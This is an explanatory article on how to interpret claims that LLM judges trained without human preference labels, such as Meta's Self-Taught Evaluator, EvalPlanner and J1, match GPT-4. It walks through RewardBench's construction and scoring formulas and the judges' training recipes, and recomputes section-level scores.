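# How to interpret claims that AI judges trained without human labels match GPT-4

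## What the claims say and how a judge is scored

An LLM judge is a language model that assesses text other language models wrote. A pairwise judge reads an instruction with two answers and picks the better one. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and gives it a score. Both kinds usually write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving a verdict. Scalar reward models, an older design, output one number for an answer without an explanation. Developers use judges and reward models to rank language models and to supply the reward signal when training a model to give better answers.

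*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The instruction contains a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks only for the place's name and type. Response A lists both but adds the location and price range, while Response B lists only the name and type. The judge, a model called EvalPlanner, writes a plan with its own reference answer, checks both responses against the plan, and picks B. Its reasoning is slightly wrong, because the reference answer gives the type as "French pub" and the judge therefore marks both responses down for leaving out "French". The verdict is still right, and benchmarks for judges score only the verdict.

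GPT-4 became the usual AI judge in 2023. That year Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and reported that strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still cites that result as a foundation of the practice, but notes that even the best judges have systematic biases. Leaderboards adopted GPT-4 as a fixed judge, so it became the standard against which other judges were compared. "GPT-4-class evaluator" means GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge, with no extra training. These models are now old, but the papers at issue use them as the baseline.

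The alternative to prompting a large general model is to train a dedicated judge. The standard training data are preference pairs, each made up of an instruction and two answers, one of which has been marked as better, usually by a person. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to avoid human labels. They are expensive, especially for code and mathematics, where the annotators have to be experts, and they become outdated because they were collected on the answers of older, weaker models. Annotators also disagree with one another, which is why models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on some well-known sets of human preferences, according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024).

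Synthetic pairs are appealing because the way a pair is made determines which answer is better, so nobody has to vote. The approach has since spread beyond text, and *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies it to judges of image tasks.

### The three headline claims

All three main cases come from Meta, and all three report a score on RewardBench, a test from 2024 that consists of preference pairs.

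In August 2024, Wang and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Evaluator. They started training from Llama-3-70B-Instruct (the seed model) and raised its RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. The score was 88.7 with a majority vote, in which the judge evaluates each pair 32 times and the most common verdict counts. They wrote that this "outperforms commonly used LLM judges such as GPT-4" and matches the best reward models trained with labeled examples. The GPT-4 version in their table is from January 2024 and scored 84.3.

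EvalPlanner followed on 31 January 2025. Saha and colleagues reported a score of 93.9, which they called a new state of the art for generative reward models (models that write text before judging). Their results table lists GPT-4o at 86.7, but their abstract does not mention GPT-4.

The third judge, J1, dates from May 2025. In the 26 July 2025 version of *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a RewardBench score of 93.3 for J1-Llama-70B, the larger of their two models. They write in the abstract that J1 outperforms o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, but don't name a benchmark. J1-Llama-70B beats o1-mini on RewardBench, where o1-mini scored 87.1, but not on every test in the paper.

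Only one of the three abstracts makes a claim about GPT-4, and it uses the word "outperforms". The phrase "matches GPT-4 without human labels" is a looser summary of these claims, and readers need to know what a RewardBench score consists of to interpret it.

### How RewardBench works

Researchers at Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and two universities built RewardBench to test reward models. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. A scalar reward model scores the two answers separately and wins the item if the chosen answer gets the higher score. A pairwise judge sees both answers and wins if it picks the chosen one. The main part of the test has 2,985 pairs in four sections. (An appendix to the paper prints 2,958, but the sections add up to 2,985.)

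| Section | Pairs | What it tests | Where the pairs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Telling a good reply from a clearly weaker one | AlpacaEval (290) and MT-Bench (68), two sets of chat questions |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and answers that subtly miss the instruction | LLMBar (419), a set built partly to fool LLM judges, and MT-Bench answers with close ratings (37) |
| Safety | 740 | Preferring refusals of harmful requests, but not of harmless requests that merely sound harmful | XSTest (404), Do-Not-Answer (136) and two sets of refusals (200) |
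| Reasoning | 1,431 | Preferring correct solutions to faulty ones | Mathematics from PRM800K (447) and code in six programming languages from HumanEvalPack (984) |

Very few of these labels came from human votes. In the AlpacaEval pairs, the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weak one. In the code pairs, one program works and the other has a bug, and the two sometimes differ by only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues then checked the pairs by hand. They list the shortage of human preference data among the benchmark's limitations and warn that formatting in the Reasoning section might reveal the correct answer.

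The 105 MT-Bench pairs started from ratings that GPT-4 had given to the answers, so GPT-4 slightly influenced the answer key of a test on which it is the baseline. Chat Hard matters more to the claims because almost half of its pairs were made in nearly the same way as Wang and colleagues' training pairs. In 134 of them the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction, and in another 92 it responds to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote. For the training pairs, a model alters the instruction slightly, and a good answer to the altered version serves as the bad answer to the original.

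Hand-checking also leaves some pairs in which the chosen answer is only slightly better than the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues print one such pair as an accepted example. The task is to count how often "Amazon", "river" and "you" occur in a paragraph. "Amazon" occurs seven times, but the chosen answer counts two and the rejected answer counts one. Both are wrong, yet a judge gets credit for preferring the chosen one. One odd pair does little harm in a set of almost 3,000, but the answer key is imperfect, so very small gaps between high scores should not carry much weight.

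Lambert and colleagues calculate the headline number from section scores, each of which is the accuracy on one of the four sections. In Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, mathematics and code each contribute half of the score, although there are more than twice as many code pairs as mathematics pairs. The January 2024 version of GPT-4, for example, got 76.3% of the mathematics pairs and about 97.6% of the code pairs right, so its Reasoning score is 86.9. If every pair had counted equally, it would have scored about 91.

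The overall score is then the average of the section scores, regardless of section size. Because Chat has few pairs, one Chat pair moves the overall score as much as five or six code pairs.

There is one more ingredient, the "prior sets". These are four older preference test sets with about 17,200 pairs, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, Reddit-style questions and summaries. Mostly they hold human labels. Lambert and colleagues included them for consistency with earlier research, but at half weight, citing noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks. With P for the unweighted average over the four prior sets, the full formula is:

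Overall = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × P) / 4.5

For the January 2024 GPT-4 that is (95.3 + 74.3 + 87.2 + 86.9 + 0.5 × 70.9) / 4.5, or 84.3. The plain average of its four main sections would be 85.9. Both formulas are in use, so anyone comparing two overall scores has to find out which formula produced each. Ai2's published code runs the prior sets only if the user adds an option, and where the original paper has no prior-set score for a model, as with one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the overall score is the mean of the four sections. The conference version, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), kept the same pair counts and scoring rule.

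### What a guess would score

A judge that guesses at random scores about 50% on RewardBench, because each pair has two answers and the judge sees them in one order. The seed model's 75.4% is therefore only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Many pairwise judges have position bias, meaning they change their verdict when the order of the two answers changes. The usual remedy is to measure position-consistent accuracy. The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A judge that guesses at random, independently each time, gets credit for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs on average. A judge that always picks the first answer would get about 50% on a test with shuffled order, but 0% on position-consistent accuracy, because it is wrong in one of the two orders for every pair.

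Whitehouse and colleagues report a case of near-guessing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with no judge training, pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. It picked the right answer in 54.7% of pairs with the answers in one order and 54.1% in the other, but was right in both orders for only 30.2%. Two independent guesses with those success rates would both be right about 29.6% of the time. So 30.2% is weak but not worse than chance, because the 50% chance level applies to a single order.

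Papers often report single-order and both-order scores in the same table. For J1-Llama-70B, Whitehouse and colleagues list 93.3 on RewardBench, scored in a single random order, and 60.0 on JudgeBench, a harder test scored in both orders. Part of that drop comes from the stricter scoring rule rather than the harder questions.

### Three meanings of "matches GPT-4"

At its weakest, the phrase means that two judges have about the same average on one benchmark. The comparison of 88.3 with 84.3 is a claim of this sort, and it does not imply that the judges give the same verdicts. Two judges that each get 84% of pairs right could disagree on as many as 32% of them, if they never get the same pair wrong. Agreement with a particular model has to be measured separately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures how often its trained judges agree with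 gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose verdicts it treats as the gold standard.

A stronger reading is that the judge is as accurate as GPT-4 on each kind of task. The Self-Taught Evaluator does not meet this standard. It leads GPT-4 by about ten points on Chat Hard but scores 81.0 on Reasoning, against GPT-4's 86.9. That may be a fine trade for a developer who wants to grade chat replies, but one who wants to check mathematics would get a less accurate judge and could not tell this from the overall average.

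Most readers probably also infer a third claim, that a developer could replace GPT-4 in a pipeline with the new judge and get results at least as good. No RewardBench score can establish this alone. Lambert and colleagues themselves say it is unresolved whether the benchmark's results correlate with later training. Whether the replacement works may also depend on what the judge is used for. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, from LMArena, which collects people's votes on chatbot answers, suggests that accuracy may be the better measure for judges that rank single answers, as in training, while judges that rank whole models may be better measured by whether they put the models in the same order as people do. Human preferences also remain an important reference for validating any automatic judge, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out, and that includes a judge trained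 without human votes.

Hui Huang and colleagues disputed the substitute claim before the Meta papers came out. Their 2024 study, cited in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is titled "Fine-tuned judge model is not a general substitute for GPT-4".

A sensible way to check any such claim is to first ask what human input remains in the training signal of a judge that used no human votes. The reader can then split the overall score into its sections and confirm that both sides used the same formula. The next step is to find out which version of GPT-4 was tested, who ran it and with what prompt, and then to correct for response order, majority voting and chance. If the judge still leads, the reader can check whether it also leads on held-out benchmarks, which the developers used neither for training nor for choosing among versions of the judge. The last step is to compare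 the judge's verdicts with those of people and see what happens when the judge supplies the reward for training another model.

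## How judges are trained without human labels, and what human input remains

The three Meta judges learned from largely the same synthetic pairs, so their training methods differ mostly in how they use each pair. In most pairs, the bad answer responds to an altered version of the prompt. EvalPlanner and J1 add mathematics problems, for which the developers checked a model's final answer against a known solution.

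### The Self-Taught Evaluator step by step

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record the chats. Many of these prompts are messy or easy, so Wang and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, sort them into categories such as coding, creative writing and summarization. They kept 20,582 prompts from the reasoning category because they expected these to be hard.

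Each prompt then goes through a loop:

1. Mixtral answers the prompt in the normal way. This is the good answer.
2. Mixtral writes an altered prompt, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to it. That answer becomes the bad answer to the original prompt.
3. The judge sees the original prompt with both answers in random order and writes 15 separate judgments, each with a reasoning trace and a verdict.
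4. A filter removes every judgment with the wrong verdict and keeps one of the rest at random. If all 15 are wrong, the pair drops out for that round.
5. The developers fine-tune the seed model on the judgments they kept, and the resulting judge writes the judgments for the next round.

Suppose a user asks, "My train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" and Mixtral correctly answers 16:15. The altered prompt might be "My train arrives at 14:40 after a trip of 95 minutes. When did it leave?", for which the right answer is 13:05. That answer, with its correct working, becomes the bad answer to the first question. Suppose the judge then sees 13:05 as answer A and 16:15 as answer B, and picks B in nine of 15 judgments. The filter removes the six judgments that picked A, and one of the nine enters the training set. After retraining, the judge might pick B 13 times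 out of 15. It might also get a harder pair right once or twice after getting it wrong every time before, and that pair would then enter the training set too.

Every round of fine-tuning restarts from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The improved judge is used only to write better judgments, and its weights are then discarded. The model is trained to write only the judgment, not Mixtral's answers. Wang and colleagues also balanced the number of "A is better" and "B is better" verdicts, since otherwise the model could do well by favoring one position.

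The seed model scored 75.4 on RewardBench, and the five rounds raised the score to 83.9, 86.0, 87.5, 87.7 and then 88.3. About two thirds of the total gain came in the first round.

The filter is lenient because it checks only the verdict. A judge that flips a coin will be right at least once in 15 tries more than 99.99% of the time. Even if the judge has only a 10% chance of getting a particular pair right on each try, the pair passes the filter 79% of the time, assuming the tries are independent. Some of the remaining traces must therefore have reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and the model trains on those too.

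The labels can also be doubtful. Wang and colleagues print one training example in which the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers calculate 35%. The judgment ranks the answer that calls this a "percentage difference" above the one that calls it a "percentage increase", which seems a weak reason to prefer it. The altered prompt was evidently so close to the original that its answer fits both, so the label is close to arbitrary and the judge learns to justify it.

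A simpler way to get a bad answer is to ask a model for one. Wang and colleagues tried this on the same reasoning prompts, and the resulting judge scored 80.7, against 83.8 for the altered-prompt method. They offer little explanation, but a likely one is that deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot. In the train example, such an answer might be rude or claim that nobody can know when trains arrive, and a judge could reject it without doing the arithmetic. The answer "13:05" is polite and correctly worked, so a judge can reject it only by reading the question carefully. A less flattering possibility is that the altered-prompt method scored higher because its pairs more closely resemble many of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs.

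### EvalPlanner: learning from wrong judgments too

Unlike the Self-Taught Evaluator, which discards its wrong judgments, EvalPlanner uses them. Saha and colleagues started from 17,588 of the same WildChat pairs and added 4,141 pairs from MATH, a set of math problems with known answers. Mixtral wrote several solutions to each MATH problem. In each pair, the good response was a solution with the correct final answer and the bad response was one with an incorrect final answer.

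Saha and colleagues also separated the judge's plan from its execution. The judge writes the plan from the prompt, without seeing the two answers. For the train question, a plan could be to add 95 minutes to 14:40 and check which answer matches the result. For every pair, they sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the answers, which makes 40 traces per pair. A trace counts as right if its verdict is right.

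Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on right traces, which teaches the model the format. After that come two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from a preferred text and a rejected one. Here both texts are judgments of the same pair, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. In its standard form, DPO minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(right) / p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong)) ] )

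In this formula, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a trace, and p₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model from before the training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model is kept close to the fixed copy. The loss falls when the right trace becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. If three of the four executions of a plan are right and one is wrong, the plan provides three such comparisons, but it provides none if all four are right.

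In a smaller experiment by Saha and colleagues with 2,500 MATH problems, more than half of the improvement came from DPO, the step that contrasts right traces with wrong ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores 84.0 on RewardBench. Fine-tuning it on right traces raised the score to 86.8, and adding DPO raised it to 90.5. Training the starting model to give verdicts without reasoning instead raised its score to 86.2.

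The second round of DPO used new pairs, and the judge from the first round wrote new traces for them. The full EvalPlanner scored 92.3 after a first round on 5,000 pairs and 93.9 after the second round on the remaining 17,000. It scored only 92.5 when trained on all 22,000 pairs in a single round, so most of the benefit seems to come from having an improved judge write the traces.

### J1: a reward for each correct verdict

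To train J1, Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's synthetic pairs, about 22,000, but replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments of each pair, a program gives each judgment a reward of 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded judgments more likely. No one writes or selects example traces, and the reasoning can take any form that leads to correct verdicts. They also tried a penalty for wrong verdicts and a bonus for correct formatting, but neither improved the 8B model on RewardBench.

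The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each sample against the other samples for the same input. J1 uses five. The advantage of a sample, which determines how strongly training pushes it up or down, is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the five judgments of the train pair earn rewards of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.6. The squared distance from the mean is 0.16 for each of the three correct judgments and 0.36 for each of the two wrong ones. The average over all five is 0.24, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three correct judgments and lowers it for the two wrong ones, with a limit on how large one update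 can be.

This calculation divides the sum of squared distances by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by one less than the group size, which gives +0.73 and −1.10. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate, and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when all rewards are equal.

When the rewards are all equal, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. This happens often once the judge is accurate. If each judgment of a pair has a 90% chance of being correct, all five will agree about 59% of the time. If the chance is 60%, they will agree only about 9% of the time. GRPO therefore concentrates training on the pairs that are difficult for the judge.

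Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If one judgment out of five is correct, it has an advantage of +2.0 and the others have −0.5. This helps when the judge has just found the solution to a hard problem, but it does harm when the label is wrong, because training then makes four sensible judgments less likely and reinforces the mistaken one most strongly. The percentage example shows that doubtful labels occur in this kind of data, although nobody has published a count for these 22,000 pairs.

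To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair of answers into the same training batch. They also tested a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. If the judge picks the answer 16:15 only when it comes second, the normal reward is 1 for one order and 0 for the other, while the consistency reward is 0 for both. The headline J1 models were trained on both orders but without the consistency reward.

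On RewardBench, reinforcement learning did not beat DPO. When trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same pairs, EvalPlanner, which uses DPO, scores 93.8, and J1, which uses reinforcement learning, scores 93.3. J1's advantages are on other tests, but its approach has become common. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the final verdict as the dominant way to train judges, and criticizes it for ignoring any written explanation of why one answer is better.

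The recipe doesn't work everywhere. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical tasks, such as checking clinical calculations. They made their pairs by inserting errors into reference answers from existing human-labeled benchmarks. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the smaller J1 was trained from, lowered its correctness by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best result, 0.81, came from fine-tuning on judgments by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, before reinforcement learning. The version that worked therefore depended on both a stronger outside judge and labeled benchmarks. This is not an exact replication, because they trained only a small set of added weights.

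### What human input remains

None of the three judges learned from people's votes on the training pairs. Human work still enters at several other points.

| | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,582 from WildChat | 17,588 from WildChat, 4,141 from MATH | Same data as EvalPlanner |
| What decides the better answer | The altered prompt | The altered prompt, or the known answer for MATH | Same as EvalPlanner |
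| Who wrote the answers | Mixtral | Mixtral | Mixtral |
| Who wrote the judgments | Mixtral in round one, then the judge | The seed model, then the judge | The judge |
| Seed model and its RewardBench score | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 75.4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 84.0 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 85.4 |
| RewardBench score after training | 88.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 |

The prompts are the most visible human contribution. A model writes the altered prompts, but only to produce bad answers, and the judge always evaluates answers to a prompt that a person wrote. The choice of prompts also affects the judge's performance. When Wang and colleagues used WildChat's coding prompts instead of the reasoning prompts, the first-round score fell from 83.5 to 79.4. A developer without a large stock of real user prompts could not expect the same result from this method.

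People also wrote the instructions for judging. The Self-Taught Evaluator uses the standard prompt from MT-Bench, which tells the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". J1 and EvalPlanner give the judge more freedom to set its own criteria, but their prompts still describe what an impartial judge should do.

Much more human judgment went into the seed models. All of them are "Instruct" models, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions and give answers people like. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this tuning for the Llama 3 family. Annotators talked to the models, compared two responses at each turn and rated how much better the preferred one was, on a scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Sometimes they also edited the preferred response to improve it. Meta used the comparisons to train a reward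 model and to tune the language models with DPO, in six rounds with new annotations each time. So the seed models had already learned from human preferences through DPO, the same algorithm that EvalPlanner later applied to judgments.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, listing as a limitation that their method needs a seed model that is "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences". Consistent with this, the judge became much better at safety questions although its training prompts came only from the reasoning category. The seed model probably had most of the relevant preferences already, and training taught it to apply them when comparing answers.

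The recipes are also hard to compare because they start from different seed models. EvalPlanner scores 5.6 points higher than the Self-Taught Evaluator, but its seed model started 8.6 points higher, so it would be wrong to credit the whole difference to planning and DPO.

The known answers in MATH are also a form of human labeling, at least for EvalPlanner and J1. Each problem came with a reference answer that determined which of two solutions was better, although no person compared them. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) count such reference answers as human supervision of individual examples, even if a program does the checking, because training on new problems requires new answers. By this standard, about 19% of EvalPlanner's pairs have human labels.

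EvalPlanner apparently did not need known answers to get a high overall score. Saha and colleagues trained one version on 2,500 MATH problems, which have known answers, and another on 2,500 WildChat prompts, which do not. The section scores they report average 90.5 for the MATH version and 90.6 for the WildChat version, though the two have different strengths. J1 also chose among versions of its judge by RewardBench score, which gave the benchmark's answer key some influence on the final model.

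Yang and colleagues place self-trained evaluators like Wang's on the border between methods that rely on human judgments and methods that don't, which seems right. "Trained without human preference labels" accurately describes the training stage in all three papers, but "trained without human labels" is too strong for EvalPlanner and J1 because of the MATH answers. It would be false to claim that any of these judges developed its standards without human input.

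### What Mixtral contributed

Help from another AI model adds no new human labels, but it does affect whether a judge is "self-taught". *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which compares the training recipes of open judges, describes the Self-Taught Evaluator as learning from its own judgments, in contrast to judges that learn from a stronger model or from human votes. That description is accurate only from the second round on. In the first round, Llama learned from Mixtral's judgments of answers that Mixtral had also written.

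Wang and colleagues tested three ways of dividing the first-round work between the models. In each case they trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the result.

| Who wrote the answers | Who wrote the judgments | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 81.4 |
| Mixtral | Llama 3 | 80.0 |
| No training | No training | 75.4 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained 6.0 points from its own answers and judgments, and 8.5 points when Mixtral supplied both. Llama 3 could therefore get most of the improvement without Mixtral. The extra gain seems to have come from Mixtral's judgments. Changing the judge from Llama 3 to Mixtral added 3.9 points when the answers were Mixtral's, while changing the answers from Llama 3's to Mixtral's lowered the score by 1.4 points when Llama 3 was the judge. There is no result for Mixtral judging Llama 3's answers, so the comparison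 is incomplete.

The 2.5-point gap between the all-Mixtral and all-Llama versions is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives 83.5 for a first-round judge trained on synthetic pairs from Llama 3, which would nearly eliminate the gap. The published 88.3 comes from the run that began with Mixtral. Later rounds might have closed or widened the gap.

### How the synthetic pairs compare with human labels

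The best evidence on whether human labels would have helped comes from HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from the chip company NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that about 1,000 annotators took part, and at least three of them rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The developers recruited two more annotators where the first ones disagreed strongly, and discarded about half of all annotations. The final set has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

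Wang and colleagues at Meta also ran their own training loop on HelpSteer2. They combined the five ratings into one score per answer, with a negative weight for verbosity, and labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. As before, the judge wrote judgments, the filter removed those that disagreed with the label, and they trained the seed model on the rest.

| Round | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 pairs |
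|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | Not reported |

In their introduction and main results, Wang and colleagues compare 88.3, from the fifth round on synthetic pairs, with 85.6, from the first round on human labels. This comparison favors the synthetic pairs. The best result with human labels is 87.0, so the lead is 1.3 points, or 0.7 after four rounds of each. Human labels were ahead in the first two rounds.

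A different design scored higher with the same labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on HelpSteer2 by adding a layer to Llama 3 70B that predicts the five ratings directly. It scored 88.8, half a point above the Self-Taught Evaluator without voting and practically equal to its 88.7 with voting. (All of these scores are plain averages of the four sections, so they are comparable.) The reward model used roughly ten thousand labeled pairs and started from the base version of Llama 3, which had not gone through Meta's tuning on human preferences. The Self-Taught Evaluator needed no new labels, but it started from the Instruct version, which had already gone through that tuning.

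Results also depend on which human labels are used. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model on each of three older sets of human ratings and got scores of 79.1, 73.9 and 66.1. The lowest score came from the first version of HelpSteer, which had only one annotator per answer. Synthetic pairs would look far better than any of those sets, but they score slightly above or below HelpSteer2, depending on the type of model.

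Combining the two sources did not clearly help either. Wang and colleagues mixed synthetic and HelpSteer2 pairs in five different proportions and trained for one round on each mixture. The scores ranged from 83.3 to 85.8, compared with 85.6 for human labels alone, and didn't rise or fall steadily with the share of human labels. A mixture with five synthetic pairs per labeled pair scored 85.8, but a mixture with two per labeled pair scored 83.3. Given this scatter, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one recipe is better than another.

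These results are good evidence that a developer who already has a well-tuned model can build a strong judge for RewardBench without paying for new preference labels. They don't show that human labels have little value, because the seed model had already benefited from many of them and the two training sets differ in more than their labels. The synthetic set had about twice as many pairs, all with reasoning prompts. HelpSteer2 has mostly general chat prompts, and its makers removed many coding prompts because the annotators weren't programmers. RewardBench's constructed labels may also favor synthetic training. To isolate the effect of the labels, someone would have to ask people to vote on the synthetic pairs, train one judge on those votes and another on the original labels, and test both on pairs that people had judged.

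## Breaking the headline score into its parts

Wang and colleagues report that the Self-Taught Evaluator scores 88.3 on RewardBench, 4.0 points above the 84.3 they list for the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Scoring both models with the same formula reduces the lead to 2.4 points. The other 1.6 points come from mixing two scoring formulas in one table, which anyone can check by recalculating from the section scores.

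### Recomputing the averages

Readers can check the total by averaging the four section scores. For the Self-Taught Evaluator after its fifth round, the average is (96.6 + 84.2 + 91.5 + 81.0) / 4 = 88.3, which matches the printed total. For GPT-4 the average is 85.9, but the table lists 84.3. For the seed model it is 76.1, but the table lists 75.4.

The prior sets, which count at half weight in RewardBench's original formula, explain both mismatches. Including them turns GPT-4's 85.9 into 84.3. Lambert and colleagues list a prior-set score of 70.4 for the seed model, and the same formula reproduces its printed total:

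Seed model: (304.2 + 0.5 × 70.4) / 4.5 = 75.4

The 88.3 total can't include the prior sets. Under the full formula, the judge would have needed to score about 88 on those sets to reach it, and the best prior-set score among the top 20 open models in Lambert and colleagues' table is 75.3. Wang and colleagues apparently copied the totals for GPT-4 and the seed model from RewardBench's published results and calculated their own judge's total as a plain average.

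If the Self-Taught Evaluator had GPT-4's prior-set score, the full formula would give it 86.4, which is 2.1 points ahead of GPT-4. So the lead is a little over two points under either formula, provided both judges are scored with the same one.

The mismatch also inflates every gain over the seed model by about 0.6 points. The total gain is 12.3 points, not 12.9, and the first-round gain is 7.9, not 8.5. EvalPlanner and J1 need no correction, because their totals and the 86.7 for GPT-4o are all plain averages.

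### Which sections supply the gain

| Section | Seed model | Self-Taught Evaluator | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Gain over seed | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 95.3 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 74.3 | +25.3 | +9.9 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 87.2 | +22.3 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 86.9 | +2.5 | −5.9 |
| Plain average | 76.1 | 88.3 | 85.9 | +12.3 | +2.4 |

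Chat Hard and Safety account for about 97% of the net gain over the seed model. The Chat score had almost no room to improve, and the Reasoning score barely changed.

The lead over GPT-4 is narrower still. The judge scores 9.9 points higher on Chat Hard, which means about 45 more correct verdicts out of 456. Because each section makes up a quarter of the average, those 45 verdicts add 2.5 points to the overall score, slightly more than the judge's entire lead on a test of almost 3,000 pairs.

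### Changing the weights

RewardBench gives Chat Hard and Reasoning the same weight, although Reasoning has three times as many pairs. A simple robustness check is to weight each section by its number of pairs instead:

Self-Taught Evaluator: (358 × 96.6 + 456 × 84.2 + 740 × 91.5 + 1,431 × 81.0) / 2,985 = 86.0

GPT-4: (358 × 95.3 + 456 × 74.3 + 740 × 87.2 + 1,431 × 86.9) / 2,985 = 86.1

The judge's lead disappears, although this result is only approximate because the Reasoning score itself gives mathematics and code equal weight. If every pair counted equally, GPT-4 would score about 88.0, since it did very well on the code pairs, which outnumber the mathematics pairs. Wang and colleagues don't split their judge's Reasoning score into mathematics and code, so its exact score on this basis is unknown. It would beat 88.0 only if it got more than about 92% of the code pairs right, which would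 put its mathematics accuracy below 70%.

Neither weighting is right for every use. Ai2 weighted the sections equally so that a large one would not dominate the score, which is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but a developer can choose weights that match a particular use. If the other three sections share the remaining weight equally, the Self-Taught Evaluator stays ahead of GPT-4 as long as Reasoning counts for less than about 47%. A developer who mostly grades mathematics and code might give Reasoning 70%, which would put GPT-4 ahead by 2.6 points.

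J1 passes the same check easily. The section scores Whitehouse and colleagues report for J1-Llama-70B average 6.5 points above GPT-4o's, and weighting by pairs increases the lead to 7.1 points.

### Why Chat Hard rose so much

One possible explanation is that the judge trained on pairs much like the ones in the test. All but 37 of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, describe five ways of making its pairs:

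| LLMBar subset | Pairs | Where the bad answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, asked for an answer that looks good but is unhelpful or wrong |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers, who built the pair by hand |
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, filtered and corrected by hand |

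GPTInst is made in almost the same way as the Self-Taught Evaluator's altered prompts. Neighbor instead finds the similar instruction by search. If the instruction asks for three synonyms of "happy", the search might return one that asks for three sentences containing "happy", and three well-written sentences would then be the bad answer.

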